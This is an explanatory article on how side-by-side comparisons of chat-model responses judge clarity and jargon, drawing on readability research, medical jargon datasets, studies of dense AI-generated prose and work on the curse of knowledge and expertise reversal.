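# Side-by-side comparison of chat-model responses: why judgements of clarity and jargon differ between readers and graders

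## What a side-by-side comparison is, and what clarity and jargon mean

In a side-by-side comparison, or pairwise comparison, someone reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, or calls a tie. Companies that build chat models (the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) use these judgements to choose between versions of a model and to train the next one. Public leaderboards use them to rank models from different companies. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) traces the method to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's "comparative judgment" of 1927, in which a person compares two items and decides which better meets a given criterion. Teachers have since used it to assess students' writing, with more consistent results.

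If one response gets a date wrong, anyone who looks the date up can see which response is better. Clarity is harder to judge because a sentence that one person reads easily can confuse another. How someone judges it therefore depends on what they already know and what question they think they are answering.

Suppose a patient asks why a blood-pressure pill causes a cough. Response A reads: "ACE inhibitors block kininase II, so bradykinin accumulates and sensitises airway afferents; consider an ARB." Response B reads: "Your pill is one of the drugs called ACE inhibitors. They slow the breakdown of bradykinin, a substance your body makes. When it builds up, the nerves in your airways become more sensitive and you cough. You could ask your doctor about another kind of blood-pressure drug." The pharmacology is the same in both. Kininase II is the enzyme that breaks down bradykinin, afferents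 are sensory nerves, and an ARB (angiotensin receptor blocker) is the other kind of drug.

### One comparison, step by step

Arena, a public leaderboard first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, is open to anyone. The patient would type the question into its Battle Mode and get responses from two models whose names the site hides. The patient then votes, the site reveals the names, and a new pair of models answers the next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Only blind votes count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site also has a mode in which users pick two models by name, and, confusingly, only that mode is called "Side by Side".

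LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, in which each vote is one row in a table. The row holds both conversations, counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and of formatting marks, and the winner, recorded as the first model, the second, a tie, or both bad. LMArena lists no field for what the voter knew or why they chose as they did.

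Another field gives the vote's place in the session. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session. In the rest, the new pair of models had received the earlier conversation, including the response that won the previous round, and the voter had presumably read it too. This matters for clarity because a patient who has just learned what bradykinin is will find Response A easier than a patient who hasn't.

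A single comparison has little effect on a model's score. Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into one strength score for each chat model.

The second procedure starts inside an ordinary chat. *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how it works on Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data-labelling company Scale AI. While a registered user is chatting with a model, the interface offers a comparison, which the user can skip before seeing any response. If the user accepts, the current model and one other model answer the same message, both unnamed. The user then picks one of four options: left preferred, right preferred, both good, or both bad. The chat continues from the preferred response, or from the current model's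 response after a tie.

Showdown records the verdict as 1 if the first model won, 0 if the second won, and 0.5 for a tie. There are four buttons but only three values, so "both good" and "both bad" must both be recorded as 0.5. The ranking therefore counts a pair of responses that served the patient well the same as a pair that left the patient baffled.

Arena has since partly moved towards this design. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its one-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena discards skipped battles, so each of these votes is either A or B. It also found that voters in these chats favoured the response on the left, and it now corrects the scores for this tendency, called position bias. Careful designs address position bias by randomising the order of the two responses or balancing it across pairs.

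### Who gives the verdict

In both procedures the grader, who gives the verdict, is usually also the reader, the person the response is for. The great advantage of asking the user who wrote the prompt is that nobody has to guess what the patient knows. These users are not a representative sample of patients, though. By Scale AI's count, 88.6% of Showdown's users had at least some college education, and their median age was 31. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that they take part unpaid, in return for free access to expensive models. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, found that a Showdown user's profession affected which models the user preferred, even after they allowed for the topic of the prompt.

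Crowd workers are people a developer or research team recruits to judge responses, usually for pay. Often someone else wrote the prompt, so the worker has to imagine the intended reader, such as a patient. The results also depend on what the researchers ask. Petrova et al. (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found that 10% of participants' verdicts on the overall winner were ties, compared with 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety.

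Experts can be graders too. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison site that admits only clinicians and checks the credentials of those in the United States. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had given 1,571 verdicts, choosing between A, B, tie and neither. They ask their own questions, so they are users as well as experts, but they are not always the final readers. One physician asked for help explaining to patients how tension headaches, migraines and cluster headaches differ, and then judged responses that patients would have to understand.

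The last kind of grader is an AI model that a developer prompts to compare responses. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on a system for maintaining technical documentation, includes such a prompt. The model receives a customer's support ticket and two responses labelled only A and B. It must answer three questions with A, B or tie, and give a reason for each answer. The first question asks it to judge as an on-call engineer who has to act on the response. The third asks which response it would send to the customer, "setting aside formatting and style". The two questions therefore involve different readers, and a model could take the instruction about style to mean that clarity should not affect the overall verdict.

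### Why compare, and what a comparison leaves out

A developer could instead ask graders to score each response from 1 to 5, but people use scales differently, and one person's 4 is another's 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured how much this reduces agreement. They recruited 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert judged one category of painting by both methods. On Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts reached 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they scored them. The gap tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities. Paintings are very different from chat responses, but Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result for machine translation, where annotators agreed more when they saw translations side by side than when they marked errors in one translation at a time.

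However, comparing responses can change a reader's opinion of them. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored responses from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs, and the two sets of scores were inconsistent on 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that annotators attend to different qualities when they can see another response. This seems especially plausible for jargon. A patient who reads Response A alone may assume its jargon is normal for a medical answer, and realise that plain words were available only after seeing Response B.

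The larger loss is that a comparison ranks one response above another without measuring either against a standard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training models from such judgements, notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the other one. A "both bad" button recovers some of this information if the record keeps those votes separate from other ties.

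A medical study shows how much the missing standard can matter. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed a platform on which clinicians chose between two responses and also rated each for harmlessness from −2 to +2, where −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful problem. The model ranked first by preference scored −1 or lower in 18.0% of its ratings, and the runner-up in 7.2%. The clinicians did not judge all models on the same tasks, so these two figures do not settle which model is safer. Comparisons within a pair are more reliable because the same clinician rated both responses. In 4.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician rated the chosen response as less harmless than the rejected one. In 46.0%, including those cases, the chosen response was rated no better on harmlessness, so the choice rested on something else.

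A verdict also doesn't show how firmly the grader held it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the theoretical point that someone who is torn and has to choose leaves the same record as someone with a clear preference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, two OpenAI models acting as graders gave the paired responses almost the same marks, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 on a 10-point scale. They still named winners when the prompt required a choice, and on many questions the winner changed from one run to the next.

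The reason for the choice usually isn't recorded either. MedArena has an optional box for it, which clinicians filled in for 153 of their 1,571 verdicts. Leaderboards try to infer part of the reason statistically. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted the scores for length, headers, bold type and lists, and found that length had the largest effect. None of these four measures counts unfamiliar words, so any effect of jargon beyond its effect on length and layout stays in the part of the score that is supposed to reflect substance.

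### Clarity, jargon and related terms

Wu and colleagues sorted the clinicians' reasons into categories. One category, "Presentation and Clarity", covers both responses with a better layout and responses that are easier to understand. The researchers rank clarity above accuracy in the abstract, but in the results section they put accuracy second, after depth and detail. Labels this broad make it hard to know what clinicians liked about a response they chose for its "clarity", so narrower definitions are useful.

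Clarity is how easily a given reader gets the intended meaning from a text. It depends on the reader as well as the text. Response A, for example, is unclear to most patients but clear to most physicians.

Jargon also depends on the reader. A term is jargon for a reader if one group uses it fluently but the reader does not know it and the text does not explain it. "Bradykinin" appears in both responses, but it is jargon for the patient only in A, because B explains it.

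A readability measure is a number that a formula derives from the text alone, regardless of who is reading. It is typically based on word and sentence length and often expressed as a school grade. Such a formula treats "bradykinin" as equally hard in both responses. It treats "ARB" as easy because it is short, though few patients could decode it.

Comprehension is what a reader can correctly say or do after reading. Measuring it requires a test, such as asking the patient what caused the cough and what to do next. The result may not match how easy the patient found the response to read. One patient might read Response B easily but wrongly conclude that it is fine to stop the pill, while another might have to look up the terms in Response A but understand all of it correctly.

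Helpfulness, the broadest of these notions, is how well a response serves what the person needed, which includes being true, complete and safe to act on. Arena asks voters about helpfulness, so clarity affects a vote only as far as the voter gives it weight, which may be considerable. Elhassan and colleagues found that response length and ratings of clarity and completeness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.588 against 0.551). They call the first group "surface" features, which is debatable for completeness, and the figure does not separate the effect of clarity from those of length and completeness.

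Three hypothetical readers might vote on the cough pair as follows. The patient would probably pick B because they understand it, though some patients would take A's vocabulary as a sign of expertise and pick A. A physician reading for their own purposes may well prefer A, which gives the mechanism and the alternative in one line. Its advice to "consider an ARB" suits someone who can write a prescription. If asked which response to give the patient, the same physician would pick B. A pharmacology student revising for an exam would choose A because they want the terms "kininase II" and "ARB", which B doesn't use. In the first week of the course, the same student might have chosen B.

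Even if everyone preferred B, that would not show that jargon was the reason, because B is also more than three times as long as A, explains a term, and tells the patient to see a doctor. To measure the effect of jargon alone, an experimenter needs a controlled pair, meaning two versions of one response that differ only in jargon, with the same advice and as close to the same length as possible.

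## What makes the wording of a response hard to read

Long sentences, specialist terms and unusual grammar tend to make a text harder to read, and a program can count them without asking readers. These counts take little time or money, but each one misses part of the difficulty.

### What a readability formula counts

The Flesch–Kincaid formula, one of the most common readability measures, turns the average length of sentences and words into a US school grade:

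grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

In the cough-medicine pair, Response A (the one with "kininase II") has 15 words, one sentence and 34 syllables, counting "ACE" and "ARB" as one syllable each. The sentence part of the formula is 5.85 and the word part is 26.75. Adding them and subtracting the formula's constant of 15.59 gives a grade of 17.0, beyond the end of a four-year college degree. Response B has 47 words, four sentences and 66 syllables, for a grade of 5.6. Most patients would presumably agree that B is easier.

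However, the formula does not measure whether readers know the words. Suppose an editor splits Response A into four sentences: "ACE inhibitors block kininase II. Bradykinin accumulates. It sensitises airway afferents. Consider an ARB." The grade falls to 13.6, though a patient would understand no more than before. "Stop the ACE. Start an ARB." gets a grade of −2.6, which implies a preschool reading level. The formula also treats "bradykinin" and "television" as equally hard because both have four syllables.

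Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, fitted the formula to test results from 531 enlisted members of the US Navy. Each person took a standard reading test and then tried to fill the gaps in passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word removed. The researchers graded each passage by the reading level at which half the readers filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. They looked for the combination of sentence length and word length that best predicted the grades of 18 passages.

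The formula was based on tests of real readers, but they were sailors reading about the Navy. Kincaid and colleagues suspected that technical words would inflate the score of a text for technicians who already knew them. Familiarity may also explain why the passage on when to salute came out at grade 5.8 on the gap test but 9.3 on the formula. The report describes readability formulas as accurate to within one grade, which seems generous, since in its own results the formula was off by more than two grades on half of the passages. Those passages averaged 170 words, and a score for a text as short as Response A is probably even less accurate.

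More recently, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading paragraphs from news articles, each in its original form or in a version that language teachers had simplified. A good readability score should predict how much easier the simplified version is to read, as measured by time spent on each word, words skipped and backward glances. Traditional formulas, commercial systems and leading language models all predicted this poorly. Simpler properties of the words predicted it better, including length, frequency and above all surprisal, which is higher the less likely a word is given the words before it. Because the texts were news articles, the study concerns general style more than specialist vocabulary.

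### Lists and detectors of specialist terms

An obvious fix is to count specialist terms as well. *MedReadMe* (Jiang and Xu, 2024) provides a dataset for this, with 4,520 sentences from medical articles and their simplified versions. University students rated how hard each sentence was. Annotators without medical training marked the words and phrases they found hard and sorted them into seven categories. "Google-Easy" terms, probably including "bradykinin", make sense after a quick search. "Google-Hard" terms, such as "processive nucleases", need much more research. Another category covers ordinary words with a special medical meaning, such as "vector" for an insect that carries a disease.

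Jiang and Xu then added the number of specialist terms in a sentence to the Flesch–Kincaid score, with a weight of 4.85 per term, so each term raised the score about as much as twelve extra words. They trained a model to detect the terms so that the method would work on new text. The average correlation between the score and the human ratings rose from 0.476 to 0.690, where 1 would be a perfect match. The gain was largest for articles from the biology journal eLife, where the correlation rose from 0.196 to 0.644. For Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, it fell slightly, from 0.743 to 0.717.

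A count like this still treats explained and unexplained terms the same, so "bradykinin" adds one to the count in both responses. Removing every term isn't a good solution either, since the patient may need the word to search for more information or talk to a pharmacist.

PLABA, a dataset of medical research abstracts with plain-language versions, records what writers do with difficult terms. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, describe 10,314 marked terms in 400 abstracts, about 26 per abstract, and five ways to handle them:

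- Substitute a familiar equivalent, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction".
- Keep the term and explain it, which may be the only option for "duodenum".
- Generalise, for instance from "nucleic acid amplification test" to "lab test".
- Add a well-known example, such as Parkinson's after "neurodegenerative diseases".
- Omit the term if the reader can follow the point without it.

Response B replaces "accumulates" with "builds up", explains "bradykinin", generalises "ARB" to "another kind of blood-pressure drug" and omits "kininase II". A physician might object to the last two changes because they remove information, but a count of technical terms would show only an improvement.

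Annotators also disagree about which terms are difficult. When Ondov and colleagues compared annotators' choices, their F1 agreement was only 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed terms and extra ones. Many of the disagreements were about where a term begins and ends, which matters little to a reader. But annotators also have to imagine a particular reader. According to *Adapting Biomedical Abstracts into Plain language using Large Language Models* (2025), PLABA's writers aimed at people with an eighth-grade education, while Jiang and Xu aimed at people finishing high school or entering college.

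A detector learns these choices along with the terms. Papandreou, Bakker and Kamps (2025), in *Medical Text Simplification*, found only 276 terms that appeared in the same form in both MedReadMe and PLABA. Their best detector for MedReadMe had an F1 of about 0.73 on that dataset, but a detector trained on MedReadMe scored only 0.34 on PLABA. When one of the researchers relabelled 100 PLABA sentences by MedReadMe's rules, the score rose to 0.42. Papandreou and colleagues conclude that the mismatch in labels was the main cause of the drop. This seems too strong, since most of the gap remained after the relabelling. However, 100 sentences relabelled by one person are not enough to be sure.

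*RephQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put 533 public-health questions to 25 chat models and measured the Flesch–Kincaid grade level of the answers and the percentage of professional terms in them. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B averaged grade 3.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged grade 9.4, but professional terms made up nearly the same share of their text, at 3.5% and 3.4%. A developer who looked only at the grade could wrongly conclude that Qwen used less jargon.

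Qiu and colleagues set a target of no professional terms, but moving towards it can reduce accuracy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards for a suitable grade, fewer professional terms and correct content. On questions asking for advice, the share of terms fell from 4.1% to 1.4%, and accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. The target also leaves out a possible benefit of terms. The psychologists Cruz and Lombrozo have found that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying to lay readers, even though it makes the explanation harder to understand.

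### Hard sentences without specialist terms

A response can be tiring to read even if it contains no specialist terms. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) studied such wording in recent models, choosing features that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty for human readers. The examples below come from their paper, with a plainer wording added for each.

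| Feature | Example | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | We checked that every behavioural test failed on the original code |
| Long dependency | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | Has anyone made an insurance claim on the building, for instance for water damage or mould? |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the book the professor wrote" | the book that the professor wrote |
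| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes a problem |

A rare pair is two neighbouring words that never occur together in a large sample of human text. People read unexpected words more slowly. A dependency is a grammatical link between two words. In the second example, the reader has to keep "had" in mind until reaching "claims" six words later. In an object relative clause, the noun being described is the object of the clause's verb, as in "the book that the professor wrote". Such clauses are harder to read than clauses like the one in "the professor who wrote the book", and leaving out "that" removes a signal that a clause is starting.

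Stacked nouns leave the reader to work out which noun modifies which, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim". A noun used as a verb makes the reader revise a first guess about the grammar. Readers also use the difference between living and non-living things to work out who is doing what, so an abstract subject with a verb like "bites" can make them reread.

People use all of these features, and none of them is a mistake. Few readers have trouble with "the book the professor wrote", for example. Clark and colleagues asked whether models use these features more often than necessary.

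### Fourteen models compared with people and with paraphrases

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were recent: four Claude models from Anthropic, three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI, and two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of Llama and Olmo at different stages of training. Twelve models held conversations on ten everyday topics, such as taking up the guitar at 40, for up to 12 replies each. The nine recent models also looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed their fixes. All 14 wrote school essays, ten on each of seven assignments.

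For the human baseline, the researchers used film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange for coding, and 2,934 student essays that had received high marks. Subtitles are mostly scripted dialogue, so they are only loosely comparable to a model's advice on whether to rent or buy a home.

For the second comparison, the researchers paraphrased the models' own text by using a translation model to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have made the same point without it. But machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, which could explain some of the drop. The best evidence that it doesn't explain all of the drop is that the Llama models' text changed much less.

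All nine recent models used rare word combinations, and inanimate subjects with animate verbs, more often than the human writers did. The human figures for these two features come only from student essays, because the researchers had no equivalent figures for chat and coding. In conversation, most of the nine models also had longer gaps between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

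The comparison with paraphrases gave similar results. In chat, coding and essays, almost all the recent models used rare combinations more often than their paraphrases did, and the same was mostly true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". The models used fewer relative clauses with "that", which suggests they tend to drop the word when it is optional. They also used noticeably more stacked nouns and long dependencies than the paraphrases in chat and coding, but hardly more in essays.

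The style may come from the later stages of a model's training. The Llama models and the basic version of Olmo showed small effects or none on the rare-combination measures. The effects were larger in the Olmo version trained to follow instructions, and larger still in the version trained to reason, which matched the recent commercial models. All three Olmo versions are the same size and come from the same developer, so the later training probably explains the difference between them.

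A newer model can also use this style less. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor Opus 5, whose prose had drawn complaints from users, on 19 of 21 comparisons across the measures and settings. In eight of them, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Each model had only ten conversations and five coding sessions, so the consistent direction of the differences is more convincing than any single result.

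Clark and colleagues didn't measure any reader's understanding or reading time, which is the largest gap in this evidence. They inferred difficulty from earlier studies, which support some of the features better than others. The eye-tracking study found that surprisal best predicted reading ease, which supports the measures of rare word combinations. A measure based on the distance between linked words was not among the study's strong predictors. Even a rare word pair can be easy to read. For example, few readers would need to reread "the part most internet advice glosses over", a phrase from one of the paper's examples.

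Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, wrote the users' messages in the chat and coding sessions. A real user who was lost might have asked "what does that mean?" more often, or left, which would have changed the conversation. The study also covers only English.

### What a length penalty does to wording

Clark and colleagues suspect that models learn dense wording when developers train them on mathematics and code. A program can check the answers in such training, but nobody checks whether a person could follow the explanations. If the training also discourages long outputs, it favors wording that uses fewer tokens. They couldn't retrain a commercial model to test this, so they ran a small experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model.

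The model had to turn each structured description of events into one English sentence. It earned a reward for a correct sentence, minus a penalty λ for every token. Most of the constructions in training had two correct forms, one a token shorter than the other, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". Some runs added a second penalty, of strength β, for deviating from the original model's behavior.

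When both forms are equally correct, the best strategy in theory multiplies the model's original odds of choosing the shorter form by exp(λΔ/β), where λ is the length penalty per token, Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. If a model originally used "that" half the time, β is 0.04, and dropping the word saves one token, a length penalty of 0.01 should make the model drop it about 56% of the time, and a penalty of 0.1 about 92%. Without the penalty for departing from the original model, even a tiny saving pushes the model towards the shorter form for as long as training continues.

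The results roughly followed this pattern. Without the second penalty, every length penalty the researchers tried led the model to omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had practised. With no length penalty, the model's preference ranged across runs from never using the shorter form to always using it. With the second penalty, the model shifted towards shorter forms more gradually.

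People sometimes drop "that", but they are more likely to keep it when the next words are hard to predict, which is when a reader needs it most. The trained model had largely stopped making this distinction. Its habit of dropping "that" also spread to similar phrases it hadn't practised, such as "sure (that) the door was locked". Of the four unrelated constructions the researchers tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the second penalty.

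The experiment therefore shows that pressure for short outputs can remove words that help readers, even if nobody asks the model for dense prose. It provides little evidence about stacked nouns or nouns used as verbs, such as "calendar", and it can't show that Anthropic or OpenAI trained their models under this kind of pressure. Dense sentences also don't make a response short, since a model can drop every optional "that" and still write 800 words where 200 would do.

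### Labels that a model invents

A patient can look up an established term like "bradykinin" or ask a pharmacist about it. In a long session, however, a model may coin its own labels for things it is working on, and nobody can look those up. One user of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks over many steps) collected examples including "3-submission backtest budget" and "deception-affordance example". The user had followed the sessions and still had to ask what each one meant.

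A detector of specialist terms is little help here. It might flag "backtest", an established word for testing a method on past data, but a reader who knows that definition still won't know what the budget limits or which three submissions count. The measure of rare word pairs would flag some invented labels, but also many harmless new phrases.

Assumed context can make a text unclear even when every word is familiar. In one case, a model updated a program's description, which had said that only the first step worked, to read "All 8 steps run end-to-end". Someone who had seen the old version would find this useful, but a new reader would wonder why anyone had expected the steps not to run.

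Some users of coding agents argue that training teaches models to write for readers who share their full context. During training, the grader is often another AI model that receives the whole record of the session. It has already seen what each label refers to, so the model being trained gains nothing by explaining its labels. Models also write many of their messages to other models, or to later instances of themselves that continue the work. A model can't tell how closely its human user has been following, so it has to guess how much to repeat.

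This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. The study by Clark and colleagues fits it loosely, because most of the unusual features were stronger in long chats and coding sessions than in essays, which each model wrote in reply to a single prompt. The researchers suggest that long conversations may create more pressure to compress, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing early and late replies within the same session would help separate the two explanations, because a general habit of saving tokens should already be visible in the first reply, while an invented label needs some shared history.

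Blind votes on a public leaderboard will mostly miss the problem of labels that a model invents during a conversation, because most votes in LMArena's data came at the start of a session, when the model had had little opportunity to invent any.

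## Why the same wording is clear to one reader and not to another

An established term such as "ACE inhibitor" can save one reader time and hold up another. A physician reading Response A of the cough example recalls what these drugs do, who takes them and that they often cause a dry cough, so the term replaces several sentences of explanation. Most patients know much less about these drugs, so they must look the term up or read on without understanding it. Response A contains four more such terms: "kininase II", "bradykinin", "airway afferents" and "ARB".

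Educational psychologists explain the difference by the limits of working memory, which can hold only a little new information at once. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) describes how learning eases these limits. People store organised knowledge, called schemas, in long-term memory and use it to process new information more efficiently. A physician can treat "ACE inhibitors block kininase II" as one familiar fact, while a patient has to hold two unknown terms in mind and then connect them to a third, bradykinin, in the next clause.

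"Expertise" in this research means knowledge of a particular kind of task, as Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. A cardiologist who reads Response A easily may need the plainest available answer to a question about tax law. So the expert graders a developer recruits are experts on some of the prompts and novices on the rest.

### The curse of knowledge

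Writers must estimate what their readers know in order to choose words those readers will understand, and graders must do the same to judge a response as its reader would. People's own knowledge distorts these estimates. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) introduced the term and credits it to Robin Hogarth.

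The best-known demonstration is a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton at Stanford, which Heath and Heath (2006) retell in *The Curse of Knowledge*. Some participants tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs, and others tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120 (2.5%). Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, so they find it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks. A physician who reads "sensitises airway afferents" may find it just as hard to imagine how a patient would understand it.

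Camerer and colleagues tested whether money or practice would help. They asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports that ended in 1979. Other students saw the same reports along with the actual 1980 earnings, and earned a dollar each time they guessed the first group's average prediction to within 10%. To do well, they had to ignore the actual figure. The researchers described their guesses with a simple formula:

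guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × the first group's prediction

Someone who ignores the actual figure has a w of 0, and someone who assumes that everybody could have foreseen it has a w of 1. If the first group predicted $3 a share and the company earned $4, a guess of $3.40 would give a w of 0.4. On average, the informed students' guesses leaned towards the actual earnings despite the payment. Telling them the right answer after each guess made no detectable difference, but only 13 people received this feedback, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The bias fell by about half when students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions. Graders of chat responses don't work in such a market, and usually nobody tells them whether the intended reader understood.

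*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) tracked this bias as people learned. In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each question, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They then repeated this twice with the same questions. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate for other students rose from 53% to 57%. The true figure, from a separate group of 100 students, was 44%. Most of the overestimate was therefore present in the first round, and further study added four points.

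The students also became slightly worse at telling easy questions from hard ones. The correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. This is a small change too, but it concerns the skill that matters most for jargon. Writers who overestimate readers in general can compensate by explaining more, but they need to recognize which terms are hard to know what to explain.

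Tullis and Feder think the students misjudged how hard questions were for others because studying removed a useful sign, not because they relied too heavily on their own experience. Before studying, a student who failed a question or took a long time over it could take this as a sign that others would find it hard. After studying, the student answered nearly everything quickly and lost that sign. A pharmacist who has used "ARB" every day for ten years is presumably in the same position. This may be why good intentions help so little. Tullis and Feder cite earlier experiments in which warning people about the bias, or telling them to take the other person's perspective, did not reduce it.

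A side-by-side comparison could create the same problem within a minute. Graders who read Response B learn what bradykinin is and may then overestimate how well a patient would understand Response A alone. Randomising the order wouldn't fully solve this, because graders have usually read both responses before they vote.

### When help for novices gets in experts' way

Explanations burden readers who don't need them, so having the model explain everything is an imperfect solution if experts can't judge what novices need. Research on the expertise reversal effect has found that teaching methods that help beginners can lose their benefit, or even do harm, as learners gain knowledge.

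Kalyuga, who co-wrote the 2003 review with Sweller, gives an example close to the problem of jargon. Oksa and colleagues (2010) placed explanatory notes in modern English beside extracts from Shakespeare. The notes helped readers new to the text, but Shakespeare experts did better without them. Experts who read a note have to check it against what they already know, which takes up working memory without teaching them anything.

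Later research supports both halves of the effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, who pooled 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. On average, beginners learned more with more support, and knowledgeable learners did better with less. But the people in these studies were working through material to learn it, and someone who asks a chat model a quick question may behave differently.

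In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) studied text closer to a chat response. A science writer summarised ten scientific papers that had been popular on Reddit, once for a high-school student and once for a college-educated adult. A third version consisted of sentences from the paper itself. In the first experiment, 199 online workers each read three summaries, one at each level, each about a different paper. They rated the summaries on five-point scales and said how familiar they were with each topic.

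People who had never heard of the topic rated the plainest version 1.49 points easier to read than the researchers' own sentences. They were also 1.16 points more confident that they had understood it, and found it 0.94 points more interesting. Readers most familiar with the topic rated the three versions about the same on all these measures.

There was a reversal in how much people read. Each summary had five sections that opened with a click, and the readers most familiar with the topic left 0.68 more sections unopened in the plainest version than in the most technical one. That estimate is shaky because only 26 of the 597 familiarity ratings were this high, but the researchers found the same tendency in two further experiments with summaries written by language models. People skipped the section on the study's limitations most often. It accounted for 25% of all skips, compared with 20%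 if skips had been spread evenly. Readers who know a field can safely skip the background, but they won't already know the limitations of a paper they haven't read.

In the third experiment, the plain versions explained the technical details instead of dropping them, and averaged about 1,000 words. Readers who knew little about a topic benefited despite the length. August and colleagues therefore recommend the plainest language only for people who know very little about the subject.

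These experiments have two weaknesses. Participants rated their familiarity with the topic after reading, and a plain summary may make a topic feel more familiar. They also rated their own understanding but were not tested on it.

### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

Novices sometimes like jargon they can't understand, although the results so far suggest that they should reliably prefer plain wording. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) investigates when and why this happens, using nine experiments with 6,698 participants recruited online.

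In the first three experiments, people read explanations of three unfamiliar phenomena: why candy gives off light when someone crushes it, how crystals called wine diamonds form, and why scented candles might cause bladder cancer. The experiments differed in how good the explanations were:

- A circular explanation only restated the fact, for example "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light".
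- A minimal explanation gave part of the mechanism.
- A complete explanation gave the main steps from cause to effect. For the candy, these were that crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges energy that the material absorbs and gives off again as light.

Each explanation had a plain version and two versions with jargon. One jargon version added jargon to the plain text, which made it longer. The other replaced plain words with jargon and stayed about the same length, as in "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how satisfying and how comprehensible it was. The table shows the average satisfaction with the plain version and how much the jargon changed each rating.

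| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain version | Added jargon: satisfaction | Added jargon: comprehensibility | Replacement jargon: satisfaction | Replacement jargon: comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | −0.10* | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02* | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08* | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.83 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

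Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even when it also made them harder to follow. It had no such benefit when the explanation contained part of a real mechanism. When jargon replaced plain words in these better explanations, people found them less satisfying and harder to follow. Circular explanations with added jargon still scored lower for satisfaction (about 3.5) than plain minimal explanations (3.9), though the two scores came from different groups of participants.

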